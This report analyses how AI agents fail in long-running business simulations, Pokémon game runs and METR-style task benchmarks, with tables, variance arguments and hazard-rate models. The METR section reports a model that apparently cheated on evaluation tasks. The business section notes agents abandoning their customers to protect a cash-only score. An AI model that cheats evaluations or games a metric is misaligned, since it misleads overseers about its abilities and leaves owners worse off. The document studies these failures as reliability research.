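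Of the 16 models that Chen and colleagues ran three times each, only three made a profit in their best run, and all three also went bankrupt at least once:

- **Claude Fable 5** ended with $12.6 million in its best run and went bankrupt in one of three, on about day 385.
- **GPT-5.6 Sol** reached $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice, around day 190.
- **Claude Opus 4.8** reached $2.4 million and went bankrupt once, on about day 134.

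Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but their best runs ended with $365,000, $75,000 and $44,000 respectively, so all nine of their runs lost at least 63% of the starting money. Choosing a model by bankruptcy rate alone would therefore favor models that lost money in every run.

At the other extreme, GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in all 12 of their runs. Grok 4.20 lasted 36 days on average. One of GPT-5.5's three runs had $6.58 million at one point, but two of the three went bankrupt and the other ended with $33,000, so the run that had $6.58 million lost more than 99% of it.

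Some agents did not keep their businesses going in their most profitable runs. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers quickly, then wound the business down and had no customers left by day 420. Opus 4.8 also lost all its customers partway through its best run, after building up a cash reserve. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers until the final week. Only cash counts towards the score, so an agent that earns several million dollars early can protect its result by giving up most of its business, even though a real owner would be left without a company.

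### Eight companies competing for the same customers

Each of the eight companies in *CEO Arena* starts with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 worth of inventory, and its agent sets prices, inventory levels, marketing and investment once a week. Customers compare all the offers and can buy nothing. The score is the change in the total value of the company's cash and inventory, with inventory valued at what it would fetch in a quick sale.

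| Agent | Average profit or loss | Bankruptcies in 24 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0 |
| Rule-based program | −$47,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 9 |

Here, unlike in CEO-Bench, the most profitable models were also among the least likely to go bankrupt. Doubao Seed 1.8 had both the largest average loss and the highest bankruptcy rate, 37.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash never went bankrupt but lost almost a quarter of its starting value on average.

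A company's result depends partly on its rivals. The other seven companies together earned $221,000 less on average when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the rule-based program, and $350,000 more when GPT-6 Astra replaced it. The same agent could therefore face a different risk of bankruptcy against different rivals.

The simulation also keeps a company running under its existing policies if its agent fails to submit a decision. An agent that stopped functioning could therefore avoid bankruptcy for some time, so zero bankruptcies do not prove that an agent managed its company throughout the run.

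### Newer models in the same family

All ten bankruptcies in E-Commerce Bench came from older models. The benchmark tested more than one generation of six model families. Across these families, the oldest models went bankrupt in 10 of 30 runs and the newest in none of 35. Bankruptcies fell to zero in the GPT, Claude Opus, Gemini and Qwen families, while GLM and Kimi had none to begin with. A difference of two bankruptcies against none is weak evidence for any single pair of models, but the pattern across families is hard to explain by chance.

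Average earnings also rose in five of the six families. The exception was GLM, where GLM 5.2 earned more than GLM 5.1 on one reasoning setting but only about half as much on the other. Fewer bankruptcies and higher earnings did not always occur together. Bankruptcies disappeared between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 while average earnings stayed the same, and the average then nearly doubled with Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.7 already had no bankruptcies. Qwen3.7-Max earned more than three times as much as Qwen3.6-Plus on average, but its worst run ended below all of the older model's runs.

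CEO-Bench gives a less encouraging picture of the worst runs. The table compares the five pairs of successive models that Chen and colleagues tested.

| Older and newer model | Bankrupt runs, older → newer | Cash at the end of the best run, older → newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 → 2 of 3 | $33,000 → $11,314,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 → 1 of 3 | $71,000 → $2,399,000 |
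| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | 1 of 3 → 1 of 3 | $38,000 → $64,000 |
| GLM 5.1, GLM 5.2 | 3 of 3 → 2 of 3 | $0 → $54,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 of 3 → 0 of 3 | $0 → $75,000 |

The best result improved in every pair, but the number of bankruptcies fell in only two. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run ended with 340 times as much money as GPT-5.5's, but the two models went bankrupt equally often. These results do not show the clear decline in bankruptcies seen in E-Commerce Bench, though with three runs per model, a moderate improvement could easily go undetected.

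### The same model in different simulations

A model's bankruptcy rate in one simulation can be a poor guide to its rate in another.

| Model | E-Commerce Bench | CEO-Bench | *CEO Arena* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 5 (preview version) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 24 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| GLM 5.2 | 0 of 10 (two reasoning settings) | 2 of 3 | not tested |
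| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |

Chance alone could explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's results in E-Commerce Bench and CEO-Bench, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time if the true bankruptcy rates were equal. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference across all 11 models tested in both benchmarks.

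The rules on debt probably explain part of the gap. An agent in E-Commerce Bench can be overdrawn for nine mornings in a row and recover, while an agent in CEO-Bench cannot be overdrawn at all. GPT-5.6 Sol's five runs in E-Commerce Bench averaged 1.4 overdrawn mornings, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and the only five whole numbers that fit these figures are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4. Under CEO-Bench's rule, three of the five runs would therefore have ended in bankruptcy, close to the two out of three in CEO-Bench itself. Across all 18 models, the number of bankruptcies would have risen from 10 to 17.

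GPT-5.6 Sol might have kept more cash under a stricter rule, because the instructions given to agents in E-Commerce Bench include the ten-day limit. Its clean record still depended on leeway that many real businesses lack, such as a bank that tolerates an unplanned overdraft.

Debt rules cannot explain every difference in bankruptcy rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 were very cautious in E-Commerce Bench, where their bank balances never fell below ¥67,000 and ¥57,000 in an average run, but both went bankrupt every time in CEO-Bench. A shop in E-Commerce Bench can survive by trading on a small scale, but the software company in CEO-Bench has to find customers and improve its product while money runs out. The agent also cannot see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay.

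Forecasting seems to be part of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues asked agents every simulated week to predict their cash four weeks ahead. During the first four weeks, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 made much larger errors than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. An agent that can't predict its cash may not notice that it can't afford a plan until it has spent the money.

The simulations also use different harnesses, and when Chen and colleagues changed the harness in CEO-Bench, the results changed for both models they tried. Each bankruptcy rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and business rules.

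### Whether ambition causes bankruptcies

Some of these failures may occur because stronger models take bigger risks. An agent that invests nearly all its cash can grow faster, but has almost nothing left if a payment arrives late.

Results from E-Commerce Bench partly support this. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 earned the most and kept the smallest cash reserves. Three models kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. GPT-5.6 Sol sold enough to come first despite large losses from fraud and refunds. It spent 18% of its purchasing budget with fraudulent suppliers, the third-highest share of the 18 models, and paid customers an average of ¥1.6 million a year in refunds.

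The scoring makes such risks worthwhile. A bankrupt agent loses its ¥100,000 and ends slightly in debt, whereas a successful GPT-5.5 run ended with about ¥1.18 million. If *p* is the chance of bankruptcy, the expected final assets are about

(1 − *p*) × ¥1,177,000 − *p* × ¥10,500

This is more than Claude Opus 4.8's average of ¥498,000 when *p* is below about 57%. Someone choosing only by expected score would therefore pick GPT-5.5, despite its 40% bankruptcy rate, over Opus 4.8, which had no bankruptcies. The owner of a single shop might well pick Opus 4.8 to avoid the risk of bankruptcy.

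CEO-Bench similarly rewards risk. With bankruptcies counted as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about $3.8 million over its three runs, at least ten times as much as Qwen 3.7 Max, which never went bankrupt.

But ambition is a poor explanation for many of the bankruptcies. Qwen3.5-Plus failed most often in E-Commerce Bench and earned the least, and Grok 4.20 never came close to a profit in CEO-Bench. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in *CEO Arena* without a single bankruptcy in 48 results. They seem to have succeeded partly by cutting back in time. Astra repeatedly reduced its stock and unused capacity, and Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity but downsized when demand weakened.

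Even GPT-5.5's two early failures look more like bad planning than a reasonable gamble. The payment delay is the same for every sale, so good luck could not have brought the money in much sooner. A reserve of about 7% of its cash would have paid for the shops until revenue arrived and slowed the agent's growth only slightly.

Comparing different models cannot settle the question, because they also differ in skill. Comparing runs of the same model would be a better test. If ambitious spending causes the bankruptcies, the runs that spend most in the first month should include both the bankruptcies and the largest profits. Researchers could also tell half of the agents to keep enough cash for three weeks of costs. If this eliminated bankruptcies and average profits hardly changed, the original agents had been taking risks for little reward. A sharp fall in profits would mean that the risks that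 led to bankruptcies had also raised average profits.

### What simple rules can achieve

Chen and colleagues also wrote a program that runs the company in CEO-Bench without a language model. It keeps prices and usage limits fixed, concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It finished with $15.8 million, 25% more than the best run of any model.

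The comparison favours the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of its rules and reported the best, while the agents had to learn how the market worked as they ran the company. Still, the result shows that an agent can make a large profit in this simulation without brilliant or constantly changing decisions. We can't tell from it how safe such rules are, since the other versions may have done much worse.

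*CEO Arena* gives better evidence about safety. The researchers found a rule-based program by searching across 75 separate simulated worlds, then ran it against the language models in 24 markets. It never went bankrupt, and its average loss of $47,000 was a better result than that of five of the eight models. The 16 bankruptcies were therefore avoidable despite bad market conditions, although the program had the advantage of being tuned to this kind of market. In AutoVend, too, a simple stock-control program earned more than every run by four of the five models.

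Fixed rules have an advantage in long runs because a program applies the same policy throughout, while an agent may forget its policy or change it after misreading an email. Agents in CEO-Bench could have written fixed rules as Python programs and run them every week. But they would first have had to discover which rules worked, with only one company per run to experiment on.

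## Repeated runs of long games

In most business simulations, an agent that runs out of money is eliminated, but long video games usually let the player continue after a defeat. In Pokémon Red and Blue, for example, the player trains a team of creatures to win eight badges and then beat the Elite Four and the Champion. If the whole team faints, the player loses half their money, returns to a Pokémon Center and carries on. An agent can therefore hardly ever lose the game permanently, and a bad run is one that finishes very late or is still stuck when somebody stops it.

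Games also make it easy to see where an agent went wrong, because every run has to pass most of the same buildings, caves and bosses. David Hershey of Anthropic set up Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream of Claude playing Pokémon Red, to learn how the model handles very long tasks. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reported after the first month that Claude had failed to finish the game in several runs.

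An agent is stuck when it keeps acting but reaches no new milestone for days or weeks. Whether that counts as a failed run depends on when the test stops. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was stuck in one building at step 48,000. With a limit of 50,000 steps, the run would have counted as a failure. The run had no limit, and the agent got out about 30,000 steps later and won all eight badges.

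Runs that never finish also complicate averages. If two runs take 100 and 120 hours and a third never finishes, the three have no mean finishing time. Their median is 120 hours, but it would also be 120 hours if the third run had finished in 121.

### Two runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) compares two complete runs of Pokémon Blue by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the independent developer Joel Zhang streamed that year. The first run took 813 hours and the second took 406.5. Zhang's harness gave the agent data from the game's memory and a text map of the places it had explored. The agent could call on copies of Gemini instructed to find paths and solve boulder puzzles, and another copy checked its play for mistakes every 25 turns.

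The gap between the two times does not measure run-to-run variance. Zhang kept changing the harness during the first run but not during the second, which also used a newer version of the model and different instructions. The second run was faster even though it included the Seafoam Islands, a difficult optional dungeon that the first run skipped.

The new instructions told the agent to play like a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game, because that knowledge had sometimes slowed it down. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine, but in later remakes the guard wants tea. Gemini confused the versions and spent many hours looking for tea, which does not exist in Blue. The report uses "context poisoning" for false information that spreads through an agent's goals and summaries and can take a very long time to remove. The vending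 agents' false beliefs persisted in a similar way.

In *On Getting Unstuck* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 similarly attributes Claude's troubles in Pokémon Red to writing down something false and then acting on it. A model's account of its own failures is weak evidence, but this one fits Gemini's search for tea.

Luck may explain some of the differences between Gemini's two runs. In the Safari Zone, the player has to collect two items and gets only 500 steps per visit. Gemini needed 17 visits in the first run and five in the second. If every visit had a 10% chance of success, an agent would need 17 or more visits 19% of the time and five or fewer 41% of the time, so an unchanged agent could easily produce both results.

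### Three Claude models on the same route

Claude Plays Pokémon marks the tiles the player can walk on and lets Claude keep notes, but it gives the model less help than Zhang's original harness did. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* (2026), a post by Julian Bradshaw and a friend, describes one run by each of three models. The table shows where Opus 4.5 spent its time. A step is one turn of reasoning, which can end in several button presses.

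| Part of Opus 4.5's run | Steps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Silph Co. | 29,000 | None lasting as long as those below |
| Silph Co., an office building | Just over 50,000 | Ignored a key card lying on the floor |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 | Left a required item behind and had to return later |
| Pokémon Mansion | 112,000 | Could not work out how switches affected the barriers |
| Victory Road, a cave near the end | Still there at step 230,000 | Could not see the floor switches for the boulders |

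Silph Co. and the Pokémon Mansion took about 162,000 of the run's first 230,000 steps, or 70%. Viewers regularly declared the run doomed, but the agent kept trying until it came across a solution. In Silph Co., the agent searched the same floors for weeks before it picked up the key card.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road after 30,000 steps, while Opus 4.5 had needed at least 199,000. Most of this reduction came from the two buildings, where Opus 4.5 had spent 162,000 steps. Even if Opus 4.6 had spent all 30,000 of its steps there, the reduction in the buildings would be 132,000 steps, about two-thirds of the largest possible total reduction. Opus 4.6 then spent months in Victory Road, stuck at the same boulder puzzles as Opus 4.5.

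Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. By then, Hershey had added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and the agent could enter longer sequences of buttons in one step. One reader of the post thinks Opus 4.7 may have pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Opus 4.7 readily tried something else when it failed, which helped within puzzles but also led it to leave caves it could have solved by persisting.

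The agent may also have been lucky. Early on, it threw away the item that teaches a creature to dig. Earlier Claude models, when confused, had used digging to escape from caves, which reset the puzzles inside. People who followed the stream disagree about whether digging would have ruined this run or only slowed it down.

### What one run per model leaves open

A single run cannot show how long a model usually stays stuck. If an agent in Silph Co. has the same small chance of escaping at every step, as in the derail-and-recover model, the standard deviation of its escape time is about as large as the mean. One escape after 50,000 steps then gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about 14,000 to 2 million steps. Opus 4.6 got through both buildings that had delayed Opus 4.5. Luck is a less likely explanation for that than for one quick escape, but Opus 4.6's average escape time is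 just as uncertain.

Comparing streams by different companies' models is harder still. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) argue in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that such comparisons are meaningless because the projects used different games, harnesses and criteria. For example, after GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* claimed that Claude and Gemini weren't even close. But a step may be a single button press in one harness and a long sequence of presses in another.

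Zhang's race between two Gemini models in Pokémon Crystal was a fairer comparison because both played the same game in the same harness. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and finished in 17 days without losing a battle. Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges by then and was projected to take 69 days to finish.

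Gemini 3 Pro still got stuck at times. It wasted hours because it assumed that an in-game radio used the left and right buttons instead of up and down. In the eighth gym, it was caught in a loop until it checked the screenshot and saw that the boulders had already fallen, which the harness's text data did not include. These delays were short compared with Opus 4.5's, but each Gemini model ran only once, so it is impossible to tell from the race how bad a slow run by Gemini 3 Pro would be.

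### Repeated runs of Pokémon Emerald

Karten and colleagues also ran five models several times each in one harness, which included a pathfinding tool and sub-agents for battles and puzzles. To keep costs down, they ended each run at the first gym of Pokémon Emerald, which average human players reached and beat in 1 hour 22 minutes. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished every time, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes.

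Sonnet's slowest run therefore took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same harness and route. One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's two runs of Pokémon Blue took twice as long as the other. Sonnet was the most variable of the five models, and luck should partly even out over a full game with many more obstacles. Even so, a twofold difference between two single runs is weak evidence that one model or harness is better.

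*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further into Emerald, with at least three 24-hour runs of each of three Gemini 3 models of different sizes. It counted how many of 31 milestones each run reached. With a minimal harness that supplied only screenshots, a text map and buttons, the median run reached 98% of the milestones for Pro, 77% for Flash and 20% for Flash-Lite, the smallest model.

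When the harness also let the model rewrite its own instructions and tools during play, Pro's median rose to 100%, Flash's results became more variable, and Flash-Lite's medians fell to between 3% and 13%. Each median is the middle result of three runs, so one of the three could have failed completely without affecting it.

### One agent tested ten times on 20 games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left out the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on. By contrast, models have read walkthroughs of Pokémon and often recall facts from them.

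The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the agent used compared with a human baseline:

level score = 100 × (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline to complete a level scores 25 for that level. It can score up to 115 by using fewer actions than the baseline, and it scores 0 if it fails the level or takes more than five times as many actions as the baseline. Later levels count for more in a game's total, which cannot exceed 100.

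*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested one unchanged harness, which GPT-5.6 Sol had written for itself, ten times on the same 20 games. The agent took about 450 actions per game. Its average score per run ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a mean of 48.5 and a standard deviation of 4.0. Lehmann and Vahdati chose this harness after seeing its results, partly because the model was fast, so other harnesses may vary more or less.

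Results for single games varied much more. Lehmann and Vahdati measured the spread of each game and found a median of 18.8 points and a maximum of 30.8. The median is close to what independent games would produce. Averaging over 20 independent games divides the standard deviation by √20, so the typical figure for one game would be 4.0 × √20, or about 18 points. The games should vary independently, since the harness carries nothing over from one to the next.

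The number of games the agent completed ranged from five to eight out of 20, so it completed at least three games in one evaluation that it failed to complete in another. Someone who needed it to complete one particular game would care more about the 18-point spread than the four-point one. A year-long business run is like one of these games, but much longer.

A newer model can leave less room for such swings. GPT-6 Astra's self-written harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6 on the same 20 games, while the final versions of Sol's scored between 12.7 and 54.0. An average of 95 could still include a complete failure, because 19 perfect games and one zero would produce that score. In a simple harness, Astra scored 99.9 on the official leaderboard. Even if that average covered 100 games, only about 10 points would be missing in total, and a single zero would lose 100. When scores are capped,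 an average this close to the maximum rules out a collapse in the runs it covers.

### Whether newer models get stuck less

Strong evidence shows that newer models get further in the same time. *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* cites an Anthropic post in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town of Pokémon after 14,000 steps, while Opus 4.6 had three badges at the same point. Anthropic's launch material for Claude Fable 5 includes a complete run of Pokémon FireRed in which the model saw only screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. But a company can choose which run to show, so readers cannot infer from one success how often other runs failed.

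Newer models also seem to spend less time stuck, and in the Claude runs this accounts for most of the steps saved. It is less clear whether they get stuck less often. Some obstacles stop a model in nearly every run because it lacks a skill, such as recognising a floor switch. A newer model that has the skill does better in both its average and worst runs. Other delays depend more on chance, such as whether the agent picks up a key card. There are too few repeated runs of complete games to tell whether these delays have become rarer.

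Researchers could test this without replaying the earlier parts of the game by saving Pokémon Red at the entrance to Silph Co. and starting an old and a new model there 20 times each, with the same notes or none. If a model is equally likely to escape at every step, 20 escapes would put its true average time to escape between 0.67 and 1.64 times the observed average, at 95% confidence. With a single escape, the range would be from 0.27 to about 40 times the observed time.

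## How failure risk grows with the length of a run

The hazard rate is the chance that a run which is still working fails in the next unit of time, such as a day. If the rate is constant, a small daily risk adds up to a large one over a year. Whether the rate is constant is disputed, and the answer affects how far results from short tests can be extrapolated to long runs.

### A constant daily risk

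Let *S*(*t*) be the share of runs still working after *t* days, and let *λ* be the hazard rate. In a very short time *dt*, a fraction *λ dt* of the surviving runs fails, so

*dS*/*dt* = −*λS*, which gives *S*(*t*) = exp(−*λt*)

With a daily failure risk of 1%, only 2.6% of runs last a year without failing, compared with 69% at a daily risk of 0.1%. For 99% of runs to last the year, the daily risk must be below 0.003%, or about one failure per century of operation.

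The formula also links the lengths an agent can complete at different levels of reliability. An agent completes a run of length *t* with probability *p* when *t* = −ln(*p*)/*λ*. Dividing this length by the length it completes half the time removes *λ*:

*t*ₚ ÷ *t*₅₀ = ln(*p*) ÷ ln(0.5)

The run length an agent completes 80% of the time is therefore about a third of the length it completes half the time, and the length it completes 99% of the time is 1/69 of that half-the-time length. For example, an agent that completes half of its 69-day runs would complete 99% of its one-day runs.

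Five clean year-long runs contain 1,825 days without a failure. If the daily risk is constant, these days put an upper bound of 0.16% on it, which works out to an upper bound of 45% on the yearly risk. Counting the five runs gives the same yearly bound, so counting days instead does not make the evidence stronger.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that success falls on longer tasks because the agent faces a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure in each further minute of human working time. The 50% horizon would then be the agent's half-life,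 like that of a radioactive atom.

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one fails the whole task. If the risk depends only on total length, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. For the six agents Ord plotted, the resulting exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. Ord did not formally compare the two fits but asked for such a comparison.

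If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon has to grow by a factor of 69, or about 6.1 doublings, for agents to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time. METR had found a doubling time of seven months, so Ord estimated that this would take about four years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would shorten the delay to about two years.

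These horizons measure how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can be left running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against confusing the two and notes that agents usually work several times faster than people. Suppose a vending business takes a person one hour a day. An agent with a half-life of 12 human working hours would then have less than one chance in a billion of lasting the year, yet the leading models on Vending-Bench 2 repeatedly do so. Most mistakes in running the business cost some money but leave it open, whereas one uncorrected mistake can fail a whole METR task.

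### METR's horizons at 50% and 80%

The table shows three models for which both horizons are available. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figures for the other two models come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
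| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The ratio was lower for all three models, so they were less reliable on short tasks than their half-lives suggest. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by 49% and the 80% horizon by only 25%. But over the longer period that METR first studied, the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. These figures date from 2025, before METR enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a statistical mistake.

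Horizons for newer models are much longer and much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks are very long, and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

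How an evaluation scores cheating can matter even more than the number of tasks. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it handled runs in which the model appeared to cheat. A July 2026 eWeek article on the evaluation gives an estimate of 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Errors in the human times are one reason to be cautious about the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than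 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any single model's horizon.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a bug, no agent could score above 99%.

### Why the hazard may change during a run

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard as the best description of METR's data. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one number, *κ*, to the exponential:

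*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

Here *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when *κ* is 1, falls with time when *κ* is below 1, and rises when it is above 1. Hamilton estimated a *κ* below 1 for every model, with values clustering around 0.6, and a *κ* of about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard at every length, but *κ* hardly changed, so the hazard fell with length in much the same way.

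The table compares three curves for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The log-logistic curve is the kind METR uses, here with an illustrative slope of 0.8.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 13 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds | 35% |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 1 hour 46 minutes | 1 minute 55 seconds | 36% |

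The lower two rows almost agree where data are plentiful but differ by a factor of nearly four at the 99% horizon. In Hamilton's fits, the gap there was about twentyfold, and the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better overall. Ord concludes that the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

A constant hazard also fits the business simulations badly. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs of E-Commerce Bench, both times on day 17. Under the constant hazard that best fits these five runs, two bankruptcies within the year would both come by day 17 only about 0.4% of the time. Early spending created a risk of bankruptcy that soon fell for the runs that survived.

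The overall hazard can also fall when no single run becomes safer. Suppose that 40% of runs start with a bad plan and have a 10% risk of failure every day, while the other 60% never fail. On the first day, the overall hazard is 4%. After 30 days, most of the runs with a bad plan have failed, and the hazard among the remaining runs is 0.27%. After 60 days it is 0.01%. An evaluator who saw only the totals might think that the agents were learning from experience.

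Recovery also violates the assumption. In the earlier model of derailing and recovering, an agent with a 1% daily chance of derailing and a 20% daily chance of recovering has a 95% chance of being at work on day 365. If derailments were permanent, that chance would be 2.6%.

### Using repeated runs to find the hazard

METR's curves mix tasks of different difficulty, just as the totals in the example mix sound and doomed runs. The falling hazard that Hamilton found may therefore only show that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that no curve of the kind METR fits, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during each task.

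Repeated runs can help to tell these explanations apart. If each task has its own constant hazard *λ*, one attempt at a task of length *t* succeeds with probability exp(−*λt*). Two attempts both succeed with probability exp(−2*λt*), which is also the chance of completing one task twice as long. The two probabilities remain equal after averaging over tasks with different hazards, provided that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute. If the hazard falls during a task, succeeding twice is as likely as completing one task more than twice as long, and if it rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long. When the cumulative hazard grows in proportion to *t*^*k*, the equivalent task is 2^(1/*k*) times as long.

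Zhao applied this test to METR's two public sets of runs. For the best models, the median factor was about 1.3 in the older set and 1.4 in the newer one, which suggests a rising hazard. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For all five of the best models in the older set, the 95% interval lay below 2 even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer set, that was true for three of the five models with enough data, and for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

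One explanation is that the hazard rises during a run, which would fit the way mistakes build on one another. Another is that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them. A technical fault shared between runs could also exaggerate their agreement. Zhao's data include each task at only one length, so they cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

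The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

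Wang and colleagues came closer to the experiment Zhao calls for by deliberately lengthening tasks. In their benchmark, HORIZON, they added necessary steps to operating-system and database tasks, and joined several web or robot tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet at each length.

If every added part had the same 80% chance of success, the overall success rate would fall from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%, with the largest loss at the start. Wang and colleagues instead describe success as stable or gently falling at first and then dropping sharply, which suggests that each added part is riskier than the one before. The drop came very early in web tasks and later in operating-system and database tasks. However, the later parts may simply be harder, and a single added part can require several new actions. These results come from two models that are well behind the best models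 of late 2026.

### Why results can spread out as models improve

Run-to-run variance depends on how often an agent succeeds as well as on how erratic it is. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let *p* be the chance of success. The average score is *p*. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the average squared score is also *p*, and

variance = *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variance of a pass/fail result with success probability *p* is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%. It shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%, so an agent that always fails has no run-to-run variance.

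The table applies this to year-long runs with a constant hazard.

| Daily risk of collapse | Runs that last the year | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.025 |
| 0.5% | 16% | 0.135 |
| 0.25% | 40% | 0.240 |
| 0.1% | 69% | 0.212 |
| 0.01% | 96% | 0.035 |

Cutting the daily risk from 1% to 0.25% makes the agent better but increases the variance almost tenfold. The variance falls again only if the agent improves further. A model whose results have become more erratic may therefore be partway between nearly always failing and nearly always succeeding. In CEO-Bench, for instance, GLM 5.1 went bankrupt in all three runs, and its successor went bankrupt in two of three.

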